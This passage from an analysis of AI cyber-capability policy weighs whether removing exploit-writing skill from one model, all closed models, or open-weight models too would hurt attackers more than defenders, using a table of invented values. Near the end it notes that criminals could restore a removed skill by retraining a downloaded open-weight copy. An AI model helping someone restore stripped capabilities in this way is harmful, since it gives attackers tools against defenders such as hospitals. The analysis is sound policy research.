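Those experiments also show why publishing a fix can help attackers before it helps users. It is harder to tell from the records whether publishing an exploit does the same. In 2026, public exploit code typically appeared several days later than before, but attacks did not come later, as they should have if attackers had been waiting for other people's exploits. This suggests that the fastest attackers write or buy their own, though the evidence is weak because the two measures cover different sets of flaws. Less skilled attackers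 do seem to depend on published code, since attacks surged after the first working React2Shell exploit appeared.

Vulnerabilities often remain open after a patch is released. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. An exploit written weeks after a patch can still work against organisations that haven't applied it. This prolongs the benefit to attackers, but it also gives defenders time to use their own exploits to find exposed machines and check their detection rules.

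### One model, all closed models, or open ones too

The effect of removal depends on how many models it covers. The next table keeps A = 100, D = 150 and e = 0.3, with invented values for how much each side can replace.

| Skill removed from | s | t | Attackers lose | Defenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 |
| All closed models | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20 | 27 |
| All closed models and all new open-weight ones | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50 | 31.5 |

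Removing the skill from one model usually changes little, because attackers and defenders can both switch to a competitor's model. Even a clear lead may not last long. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 30 April AISI reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites this result as evidence that restricting one model gains little time.

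Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that one's own choice about publishing research doesn't matter, and suggest asking what decision one would want "rolled out across the whole field". A developer could make the same argument about removing exploit skills, where the equivalent question is whether every closed developer should remove them.

If every closed model had the skill removed, attackers and defenders who needed exploits would both have to use open-weight models, which lag the strongest closed models by several months. AISI describes that gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before everyone has similar abilities. Verified access lets a bank's testers use those months. Removal would deny them this head start, because the first model able to write a given class of exploit would be an open-weight one, available to the bank and to criminals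 on the same day. Defenders could still use closed models to find and repair flaws in the meantime, if removal left those abilities intact.

Developers of closed models would also have to keep removing the skill as their models improved, since Claude Opus 5 became much better at exploitation without any training on cyber tasks.

Removing the skill from open-weight models too would hinder attackers the most, but developers who see it as a selling point would have to agree. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-5.3 to have it. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so attackers could keep using GLM-5.3 long after the skill was removed from its successors. Defenders could also keep using it if they had saved a copy and had the machines to run it.

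A capable criminal group might also restore the skill by retraining a downloaded copy, while a hospital's security team would use the model as released. If retraining raised s to 0.9 in the last row of the table and t stayed at 0.3, attackers would lose 10 and defenders would still lose 31.5.
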